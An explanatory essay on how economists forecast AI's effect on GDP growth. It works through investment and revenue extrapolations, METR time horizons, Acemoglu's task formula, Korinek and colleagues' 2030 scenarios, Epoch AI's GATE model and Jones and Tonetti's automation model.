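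Spending also has to keep rising to add to growth. An increase from $410 billion to $740 billion is about 1 percent of US GDP, so it could add at most about 1 percentage point to growth in 2026, even if everything were made in the US. Spending $740 billion again in 2027 would add nothing to growth that year. A construction boom therefore raises the level of GDP only while it lasts. Any lasting gain has to come from how people use the data centres, which the spending series doesn't measure.

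### Extending revenue until it is a large part of the economy

Revenue is a closer measure of AI use than compute is, because customers pay for what they expect to be worthwhile. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon believes its cloud business can grow more than 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. Extrapolating revenue growth can also produce much larger numbers. Suppose AI companies together took in $50 billion in 2025. Their revenue would reach $12 trillion in 2030 if it tripled every year, and $1.6 trillion if it doubled every year. A few years of data from young companies aren't enough to tell which rate will last.

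This conversion assumes that AI revenue is new output. But GDP counts only goods and services for final use, and businesses use much of the AI they buy to produce something else. If a law firm pays $100 for AI that drafts contracts and charges its clients the same as before, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $100 and the law firm's falls by $100. GDP rises only if the lawyers use the time they save to produce more.

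Adding up companies' revenue also counts some dollars twice. An AI company that earns $50 billion and pays a cloud provider $40 billion for the data centres that serve its customers adds only about $10 billion to GDP, because the $40 billion is also counted as the cloud provider's revenue. Even careful comparisons have this problem. Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output, but gross output includes the cost of purchased inputs, so it is larger than the industry's contribution to GDP.

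Falling prices make revenue even harder to interpret. If the price of a given capability falls 13-fold in a year while revenue from it triples, customers must be using 39 times as much. If they used only ten times as much, revenue would shrink even though AI was doing more work. A forecaster who extends the revenue trend is therefore assuming that demand will keep growing faster than prices fall. The forecast could be too high if demand grows more slowly, but it could also understate AI's economic effect, because customers may gain far more from cheap AI than they pay for it.

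### Turning capability into a share of tasks

The most ambitious conversion starts from what AI can do. If a horizon of 27 hours doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 2,700 hours in two years, or well over a year of full-time human work.

Small errors in the doubling time change this number a lot. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. A 10 percent error in either direction puts the result after two years between 1,800 and 4,600 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would be about 290 hours.

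Errors in the level of the horizon matter less for timing. The same analysis suggests that all the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date of any milestone by about four months at the current pace. The human times still need checking, because in January 2026 METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

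To convert a 2,700-hour horizon into output, a forecaster first needs the affected share, which is the fraction of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can help with or do. Counting every task shorter than the horizon would overstate this share, because it treats an hour of software work on a test as equivalent to an hour of any other work. Most people's work consists of tasks that take less than 27 hours, so this rule would imply that AI can already do most of the economy's work at least half the time.

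METR warns against this. Its tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to score. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee may do the same work much faster. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. A 50 percent success rate can mean that a model always fails at half of the tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

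Workplace evidence suggests a large gap between benchmark results and performance on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons based on benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general capability index. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports giving six recent models tasks from its own office in November 2026. None of them, including the two that lead its capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

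How much this gap matters depends on whether it is stable. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons at work grow as fast as horizons on benchmarks, they lag by only 18 months, and the forecast is right except that its dates are too early. Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026, when OpenAI's horizon for real work grew much more slowly than the benchmarks implied. If it keeps widening, the delay will grow too, but five months of data from one company are too little to be sure.

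Even on the benchmarks, it is unclear how much capability a doubling represents. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has evenly spaced units, as a temperature scale does, so claims about how quickly AI is improving depend on the measure. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly since late 2024, by 14 points a year, while METR's time horizons rose exponentially over much the same period. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the steps within METR's own scale are also uneven. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

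Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration is mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which extends compute trends to the end of the decade, predicts that physical work in scientific research will advance less than digital work. If so, an affected share estimated from software would be too high for laboratories, and probably for hospitals and building sites too.

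Even if a forecaster overcomes these problems and concludes that AI will be able to do half of the economy's tasks by 2030, firms still have to adopt it, and the effect on output depends on how the automated tasks combine with the remaining tasks. Jones's calculation and GATE, which also models the earlier step from compute to automation, give widely different estimates of that effect. So a forecaster who starts with a trend in capability still needs a growth model, and the simplest is Acemoglu's formula.

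## From savings on single tasks to GDP

Acemoglu's formula comes from a task-based model, in which an economy produces output through many tasks, each done by people or by machines. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, gives the example of a nurse. AI might take over charting patients' vital signs and help write discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. A forecaster has to estimate the savings on each kind of task and combine them.

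### The product formula

Many forecasters use Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, to convert savings on single tasks into a gain in TFP. Under the theorem, if an activity becomes slightly cheaper, TFP rises by the percentage fall in the activity's cost times its share of the economy's total costs. For example, if contract review accounts for 2 percent of all costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer inputs, so TFP rises by 0.2 percent. The gain is about the same wherever the freed inputs go, because in a competitive economy an extra dollar of inputs adds about a dollar of output anywhere.

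The theorem is exact only for small changes, and it assumes that prices reflect costs and that doubling every input doubles output. Under these conditions, a forecaster needs to know only each task's share of costs and the saving on it, and can ignore how the tasks fit together.

With average values for all the tasks that AI affects, the sum becomes a product:

TFP gain = labour share × affected share × diffusion share × gain per task

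The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and it converts savings on pay into savings on total costs. The diffusion share is how often people or firms use AI for the affected tasks, as a fraction of all the times those tasks are done. If lawyers use AI to review 40 of every 100 contracts, the diffusion share for that task is 40 percent. The gain per task is how much AI lowers the cost of doing the task once. For the same fall in cost, the formula gives the same result whether AI does the task alone or helps a worker do it faster.

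Acemoglu sets the labour share at 53.5 percent, the affected share at 20 percent, the diffusion share at 23 percent and the gain per task at 27 percent:

0.535 × 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.0066

In an economy with $1,000 of output, workers receive $535, of which $107 pays for tasks that AI can affect. Over ten years, firms use AI for $24.60 worth of that work and save 27 percent of it, or $6.64, which is about 0.66 percent of output.

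All four inputs come from other research. The affected share is based on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which tasks language models could speed up. The diffusion share comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated the share of work exposed to computer vision that firms could profitably automate. The gain per task is the average of the results of two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped customer support staff resolve 14 percent more problems an hour. The labour share is an average across industries, weighted by their exposure to AI.

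The diffusion share is probably the weakest of these, since the economics of installing cameras and training image classifiers may not apply to software that a worker can open in a browser. But even if firms used AI for every affected task, the formula would give only 2.9 percent. The experiments may also understate the savings because they tested models from 2023 or earlier. Acemoglu worries instead that they overstate the savings because they covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent to allow for harder ones.

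Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about them lead to large differences in the result. Doubling the affected share, the diffusion share and the gain per task multiplies the result by eight, to 5.3 percent. Aghion and Bunel's preferred inputs are 1.5 to 3 times Acemoglu's and produce ten times the gain.

### When the savings are large

As a task gets cheaper, its share of total costs changes, so further savings on it matter more or less than before. Whether the share rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

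Suppose tasks that make up 30 percent of costs become free. At an elasticity of 0, tasks can't replace one another. The economy can move the inputs it spent on the free tasks to the remaining 70 percent, so output per unit of input rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. At an elasticity of 0.5, people can also use more of the free tasks in place of some tasks that still cost money. An engineering firm with free simulations, for example, might run thousands of them and build fewer prototypes. Output per unit of input then roughly doubles, and at an elasticity of 0.8 it rises about sixfold.

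The general formula is

M = [1 − s + s × p^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))

M is the factor by which TFP rises, s is the tasks' original share of costs, p is the fraction of their original cost that remains, and σ is the elasticity. If the tasks become free, p is zero, and at σ = 0.5 the formula gives M = 0.7^(−2), or 2.04. The table gives M for smaller savings on the same 30 percent of costs.

| Fall in the tasks' cost | TFP gain, simple product | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
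|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 15% | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| 90% | 27% | 37% | 58% | 80% |
| 100% (free) | 30% | 43% | 104% | 495% |

The simple product is a little low even at an elasticity of 0, because an economy that needs 15 percent fewer inputs for the same output can produce 18 percent more with the inputs it has. The elasticity makes little difference when costs fall by half or less. A forecast that AI will save 27 percent on some tasks can therefore leave the elasticity out, as Acemoglu's calculation does. In a forecast that AI will do a third of the economy's work at almost no cost, the elasticity could matter more than any of the AI inputs.

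If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, a task that nobody has automated is a weak link that limits total output, however cheap the other tasks become. Free tasks would make output infinite if the elasticity were one or higher.

Hulten's theorem has given inaccurate estimates for large changes before. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extEnds the theorem to cover them. Oil had few substitutes in the 1970s, so when it became scarce, its share of spending rose and each further loss of supply reduced output more. Baqaee and Farhi find that such effects almost triple the estimated impact of the oil shocks on world output.

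Their result for long-run growth is closer to the case of AI. Sectors whose productivity rises slowly tend to take up a growing share of spending, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that it lowered US TFP growth by a total of 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year. If AI makes office work cheap, spending should likewise shift towards work AI can't do, and each further improvement in AI will add less to TFP.

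The elasticity is poorly measured. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, a value that earlier researchers took from an estimate for just three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below one to above one. Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume a value below 0.5 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a study of how automation contributed to past US growth.

When gains are large, it is also important to measure the gain per task in the right units. A 14 percent rise in output per hour is equivalent to a 12 percent fall in cost, so for small gains the two measures are nearly interchangeable. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with AI in consulting, data analysis and management. It extrapolates the effect of better models on workers' productivity to five years ahead and uses the result, a much larger gain of 175 percent, as the average for a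 decade. Multiplying this by an affected share of 19.9 percent and a labour share of 57 percent gives a total gain of 20 percent over the decade.

The tasks in that calculation make up only 11.3 percent of total costs (0.199 × 0.57), so they can't yield savings of 20 percent. A worker whose productivity rises 175 percent needs 64 percent less time per task, and multiplying that saving by the cost share gives 7.2 percent. The exact formula gives 9.7 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and reaches 20 percent only with an elasticity of 2, four times the value that Korinek and colleagues use. The calculation also has no diffusion share, which amounts to assuming that people use AI every time they do an affected task. With Acemoglu's diffusion share of 23 percent, the 9.7 percent would shrink to 2.1 percent.

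### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues apply the product formula to the United States at the start of 2030. They divide jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and all others. Cognitive occupations make up 62.4 percent of employment and are the only ones AI affects in the model. The labour share is 60 percent in all three scenarios.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
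|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion share | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Same gain as a fall in cost | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain from the product formula | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The gain per task is the natural logarithm of the factor by which AI raises productivity, so a task whose cost halves has a gain of 0.69. For the substantial scenario, the product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 0.032.

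The simulation uses the exact formula with an elasticity of 0.5. This matters only in the extreme scenario, where it lowers the TFP gain from 14.4 to 13.0 percent. A small contribution from faster research then raises the gain to the published figure of 13.4 percent.

The modest scenario has almost the same AI inputs as Acemoglu's forecast. The affected share is identical, and the diffusion share and gain per task are slightly lower, but the economy reaches these values in six years instead of ten.

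The inputs for 2030 are assumptions, but the starting values for mid-2026 come partly from data. Korinek and colleagues measure the affected share as the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Time on tasks where Claude only assists counts half. The share averages 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 14 percent in the whole economy. This probably understates what AI can affect, because it leaves out tasks that AI could do but few people use it for yet.

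The starting diffusion share is 10 percent. In a Census Bureau survey in late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because firms that have adopted AI use it for few tasks, and not every time they do those tasks. The starting gain per task ranges from 0.30 to 0.45 across scenarios and reflects field trials and results from firms that lead in using AI. An estimate from conversations with Claude is much higher, at 1.6, which would mean AI cuts the cost of a task by 80 percent. The starting values of the substantial scenario imply that AI had raised US TFP by about 0.3 percent by mid-2026.

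The scenarios also differ in whether the gain per task grows over time. It stays at 0.30 in the modest scenario, rises by 0.028 a year in the substantial one, and rises by 0.10 a year in the extreme one. The substantial scenario's rate has some historical support. Jones and Tonetti find that, task by task, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. If that continues, the gain from handing a task to a machine should grow by at least 0.03 a year, so a constant gain looks too pessimistic for automated tasks. The extreme scenario's rate is about three times that minimum.

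### Why GDP rises more than TFP

In all three scenarios GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP, mostly because the economy adds capital. Higher productivity makes more investment worthwhile, and automation also raises the demand for capital directly, because machines do work that people did before.

In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent above the no-AI path. Capital receives 40 percent of national income at the start and 44 percent at the end, so with an average weight of 42 percent the extra capital raises output by about 5.6 percent. Unemployment rises from 3.8 to 4.6 percent, which lowers output by about 0.5 percent. Multiplying the three effects gives

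1.031 × 1.056 × 0.995 = 1.083

which matches the published GDP gain of 8.3 percent.

How much capital the economy adds depends on another assumed elasticity. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what owners can charge for its use. They also ran the two larger scenarios with other values for this elasticity.

| GDP above the no-AI path, start of 2030 | Elasticity of capital supply 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
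|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Extreme | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |

With the same AI inputs, GDP in the extreme scenario can thus be 21 or 43 percent above the no-AI path. The value of 3 is half of a long-run estimate from earlier research. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would imply a lower value, but argue that much of the new capital would be compute, which companies can finance worldwide and build within a year or two.

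When the percentages are converted into dollars, 3 seems too high for such a short period. The model's capital stock is about 3.5 times yearly GDP. Anthropic puts GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, which implies $33.6 trillion without AI and a capital stock of about $117 trillion. The substantial scenario would therefore need about $16 trillion of extra capital, nearly all of it within three and a half years. That is about $4.6 trillion a year, or about six times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in 2026. The extreme scenario would need about $66 trillion, or almost $19 trillion a year. That is about half of GDP, whereas all US private investment today is less than a fifth.

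The calculation probably overstates the cost. The model has only one kind of capital, which earns 11.5 cents a year per dollar before subtracting wear and tear. AI chips last only a few years, so they have to earn much more than that each year, and a given amount of automated work may therefore take fewer dollars of chips. Foreign investors could also pay for some of the investment. Even at half the cost, the extreme scenario would need an investment boom far larger than the current one. A forecaster who accepts the scenario's AI inputs still has good reason to expect a GDP gain by 2030 closer to 21 percent than to 32.

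### How far the product determines the result

The model's four inputs are the affected share, the diffusion share, the gain per task and the labour share. From the modest to the extreme scenario, their product rises from 0.72 to 14.4 percent and the GDP gain rises from 1.6 to 32.4 percent, both increases of about 20-fold. The GDP gain is 2.6 times the product in the substantial scenario and about 2.2 times in the other two. Multiplying the four inputs together and then by a number between 2.2 and 2.6 therefore predicts the model's GDP gain fairly well.

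This rule works partly because other differences between the scenarios offset one another. One is the share of AI use in which AI does the task outright, which rises from 50 percent in the modest scenario to 75 and 90 percent in the others. Another is the number of new tasks for people, which falls from one for every two automated tasks to one for every four, and then to none. Both changes shift work to machines, which raises the demand for capital and therefore GDP, but neither affects the TFP gain in the product formula.

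Displaced workers also have a harder time finding jobs in the larger scenarios, which lowers GDP. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent and GDP ends up 32.4 percent above the no-AI path. When Korinek and colleagues let cognitive wages fall freely, firms keep more cognitive workers, so unemployment stays at 3.1 percent and GDP ends up 36.6 percent above the no-AI path. This larger gain is 2.5 times the product, close to the ratio in the substantial scenario.

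Another simulation suggests how much these other inputs matter on their own. It keeps the affected share, diffusion share and gain per task of the substantial scenario but uses the extreme scenario's assumptions of more automation, no new tasks and slower job changes. With a capital-supply elasticity of 1, GDP is 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, compared with 6.4 percent in the original substantial scenario. Someone comparing two forecasts from this model should therefore first check the product of affected share, diffusion share and gain per task, then the capital-supply assumption, since the remaining inputs change GDP by much less.

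### Where the growth rates come from

The product gives the level of TFP at one date, but calculating a growth rate requires a path to that level. Korinek and colleagues assume that the affected share and the diffusion share follow S-shaped logistic curves. The affected share can rise to at most 62.4 percent, the share of all cognitive work, and the diffusion share to 100 percent. Each curve passes through the starting value for mid-2026 and the assumed value for 2030, which together fix its slope. They assume that the gain per task changes linearly.

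Calculating the product along these curves gives the following TFP gains.

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Start of 2028 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Start of 2029 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| Start of 2030 | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15.4 percent in the final year because half of the gain arrives in those twelve months, along with the extra capital. If the product instead rose by an equal amount every year from mid-2026 on, AI would add 4.0 points to it in the last year rather than 7.3. GDP would end at about the same level, but growth in the final year would be roughly 10 percent.

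The exact shape of the curves matters less than the three inputs rising together. Even if all three rose in straight lines, their product would still gain 6.8 points in the final year, because multiplying rising numbers makes the result accelerate. Growth in 2030 would be much lower if most of the adoption came early. An economy that reached the same values by the start of 2029 and then stood still would have the same total TFP gain in 2030, but AI would add almost nothing to that year's growth except through capital still catching up.

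So this growth model also extrapolates, and from less data than the trends in compute or past output. A forecaster who fits a trend can check it against a series of observations, but each curve in this model has only one estimated point and one assumed point, and the speed of AI's spread follows from the assumption. A forecaster can use the model to calculate what GDP growth would be if the diffusion share rose from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years, but the model provides no evidence that this will happen.

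If the curves continued past 2030, the product's yearly gain would fall from about 8.5 points in 2030 to 7.9 in 2031 and 6.6 in 2032, as both shares approached their ceilings. The 15.4 percent is therefore close to a temporary peak, and extending it through the 2030s would wrongly treat it as a lasting growth effect.

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots. In their model, AI never affects the 37.6 percent of employment outside cognitive occupations. This is reasonable for three years, but over a longer period it could make the forecast much too low. If robots let AI affect all work, the maximum affected share would rise from 62.4 to 100 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, the effect on output could be larger than that increase suggests, because physical tasks are the main limit on output once cognitive work is cheap.

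The model also omits recessions, financial crises and the boost to demand from building data centres. According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and state that they are not predictions. The substantial scenario is in the middle of the table, but it is not their central forecast. Turning the scenarios into a forecast requires judging how likely each set of inputs is, and above all how fast AI will take over tasks, which this model takes as given.

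## Setting the pace of automation: two models that disagree

Two other growth models estimate how quickly AI will take over tasks instead of assuming a pace. GATE, the Epoch AI model at the high end of published forecasts, bases its estimate on investment, which buys the compute that lets AI do more tasks. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on how quickly machines have taken over tasks since 1950. World output grows 23 percent in 2027 in GATE's default run, while US growth per person rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075 in Jones and Tonetti's main projection.

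### How GATE gets from investment to automation

The model's technical paper, *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), describes a loop that can be followed in five steps.

1. Each year the world divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings, and AI. The AI money pays for chips and data centres, and for research on better hardware and software.
2. This spending determines the stock of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Twice as many chips, or algorithms that need half as much calculation, would each double it.
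3. Some effective compute goes into training AI systems and the rest into running them. Together these amounts determine what share of tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
4. The tasks done by people and by digital workers combine into total labour, with weak links holding it back. Labour, capital and a fixed resource such as land then produce output.
5. Higher output leaves more to invest, and the loop starts again.

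An imaginary planner decides how to divide the output in the first step. In the default version, the planner foresees the whole future and chooses the split that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid guessing how competition between AI companies will work. The model also makes it costly to expand the stock of chips or buildings very quickly.

The third step, which sets the pace of automation, has the least evidence behind it. Users of GATE can choose how much effective compute AI would need to do every task, and the defaults come from published evidence and expert opinion. There is good data on compute but, as with METR's time horizons, little evidence of how much of the economy's work a given amount makes possible. GATE also counts a task as automated once AI can do it, so the model has no equivalent of the diffusion share.

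### GATE's results and its authors' doubts

Epoch AI expected GATE to produce explosive growth eventually, but was surprised that growth could exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated. It calls the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 "far too aggressive to be plausible" and built three optional features to see what might slow growth in the model.

With the first damper, investors ignore part of the benefit that AI research brings to others, so they spend less on it. The second makes them uncertain about how far AI can go, with a 50 percent chance that it never gets past 30 percent of tasks. The third stops people from changing jobs, so workers whose tasks are automated produce nothing elsewhere. With all three on, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes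 explosive at around full automation.

This is a useful test, but only of the obstacles that Epoch AI included. GATE leaves out slow adoption by firms and companies' market power to restrict supply, and it doesn't separately model the robots that physical work requires. Epoch AI worries that adding more and more obstacles would force the model towards a desired answer. The concern is fair, but leaving out known obstacles also affects the answer. Other omissions make GATE's forecasts too cautious. The model includes no productivity growth from anything other than AI, and it can't represent AI software that improves itself very rapidly while the rest of the economy grows at a normal pace.

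A bigger problem is how much the planner chooses to invest. In the default run, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. That is roughly what the world invests in everything, and about 60 times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent on capital that year. The figure is this high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI if it could do all their work. Investing $25 trillion could therefore pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by a single year.

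Epoch AI can't fully explain why nobody invests on this scale. The first damper barely changes the figure. Adding the second lowers it to about 15 percent of world output, or some $16 trillion, which is still far above actual spending. Investors may expect regulation or special taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap, or dislike unfamiliar risks. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE may also be wrong in some important way that investors recognize. It still takes the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, and concludes that neither sceptics of explosive growth nor believers in it have good grounds for confidence.

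The planner's path shows what would be best if the model were right, and the forecast for 2027 assumes that the world has followed that path since 2025. The world did not invest the $25 trillion the path requires, whether or not it should have, so the default dates are wrong even if every equation is correct. The missing investment also changes the link between automation and growth, because growth at 30 percent automation depends on how quickly digital workers multiply, and therefore on how much people spend on them.

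### Inferring the pace from past automation

Jones and Tonetti assume that either people or machines can do a task, and that firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm switches when the machine's cost falls to the worker's cost, so it saves nothing at first and gains only later. Suppose that on the day a firm switches, processing a batch of forms costs $100 either by hand or by machine. If machines improve 3.6 percent a year faster than people, ten years later the machine costs $70 for every $100 the work would cost by hand.

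For the whole economy, this gives

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

Baseline growth is how fast the economy would grow if machines improved no faster than workers. The capital share is the part of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital. In the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew 1.2 percent a year and the capital share averaged 35 percent. The remaining unknowns are baseline growth and how much faster machines improve than workers.

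Jones and Tonetti infer the baseline from the productivity of labour, which, adjusted for labour's changing share of income, grew 2.3 percent a year. Automation raises this number even if nobody gets better at any task, because it leaves the same workers with fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour. The size of this effect is the automation rate (the share of workers' remaining tasks that machines take over each year) divided by one minus the elasticity of substitution across tasks. Jones and Tonetti put the automation rate at 1.7 percent and the elasticity at 0.3, so the effect is 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points a year. Subtracting this from 2.3 percent leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent. For TFP to grow 1.2 percent a year from that baseline, with a capital share of 35 percent, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than workers.

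The gap is at least 3.2 points in each of the five industries also studied, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. These are minimum values, assuming firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first.

Better machines mattered mainly because firms used them for more and more tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. Because of weak links, machines that are extremely good at a fixed set of tasks soon stop adding much. Computers show the same effect on a smaller scale, as their share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even though computing power has grown enormously.

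The weak point in this accounting is the automation rate, for which no official statistics exist. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If the true automation rate were half as high, the gap between machines and workers would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Changing the elasticity matters less: the gap is 2.2 points at an elasticity of 0.1 and 6.2 points at 0.5. The finding that machines improve at least 3 points a year faster is only as reliable as ChatGPT's estimates, so it is weak support for the growing gain per task in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario. In a January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their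 results.

### A slow acceleration

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines faster than they improve people. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research.

They run this loop at two speeds. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business. Growth rises so slowly that income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent, which works out to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year over 40 years. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing. Growth then exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

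The second case shows how the model responds to faster automation, but its dates shouldn't be taken literally. It starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so like GATE's default run, it was already outpacing the real economy before AI could have had much effect.

These results come from the March 2026 version, and the numbers have changed with each revision. In the January version, the gap between machines and workers was 5 points, and output was 4 percent above the constant-growth path by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. By July, the elasticity was down to 0.2 and the fastest case reached 13 percent growth by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the newest version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), in November.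 Its subtitle still includes the claim that weak links "tame the growth explosion".

People who argue about AI and growth often ask whether some jobs will always need a person. Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which 3 percent of tasks always stay with people. If automation continues at its past pace, the two paths look the same for 75 years, until late this century, though growth eventually explodes in the first and falls to 0.5 percent a year in the second. A forecaster concerned with 2040 can then leave the question open. At the faster pace, it matters before 2060.

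The model is far less certain about the distant future than about the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut for measuring how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (worker improvement + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)) / output growth

If Φ is above one, growth accelerates without limit. For private business, the shortcut gives (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or just under one, and the full calculation gives 0.95. At 0.95, growth settles at 19 percent a year, but only in the very long run. By the shortcut, an automation rate of 1.75 percent instead of 1.7 would bring Φ to one, and estimates from ChatGPT are far too imprecise to tell these rates apart. Growth starts slowly either way, because a Φ slightly above one also takes generations to have much effect.

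### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, complains that the model contains little about AI. He argues that a growth economist would have recognised all the model's building blocks ten years ago. He was responding to the January version and suggests several changes.

One option is to add digital workers as a third input, alongside people and machines, so that the slow growth of the human workforce no longer holds back output. This changes the model's results only if digital workers can take over tasks faster than past machines did, or multiply faster. The model already lets a machine replace a person completely at any task the machine can do more cheaply, so it can treat an AI system that works like an employee as a very productive machine. Faster takeover and faster multiplication are both quite possible, but then the disagreement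 is about the pace of automation, not a missing input.

Coey also points out that in the model new ideas improve machines at every task at the same rate, while real companies would aim their research at the tasks that limit output. Companies have had that incentive since 1950, so the measured automation rate already includes its effects. His point matters more for the future, because the reward for automating the remaining weak links grows as they take up more of what firms spend. The model leaves this out, so it probably predicts too slow an acceleration.

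A third suggestion is that AI could strengthen the weak link by working with people instead of replacing them. A lawyer with an AI assistant, for example, might become better at the parts of the job that only a lawyer can do. Jones and Tonetti's accounts seem to show that this rarely happened with earlier machines, since their estimate of baseline growth, which includes workers' own improvement, is about zero. But that estimate also depends on ChatGPT. At half the automation rate, it could be as high as 1.1 percent a year, so machines could have made people better at their remaining tasks.

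Coey's most important objection is that decades of past data can't show whether AI breaks the pattern. The parameters may change, for example if AI helps scientists choose better experiments. The March version partly answers him by adding the case based on the computer industry, in which machines improve much faster than the historical average. But the data can't show whether AI will speed up automation by that much, by more or hardly at all, because Jones and Tonetti's figures end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

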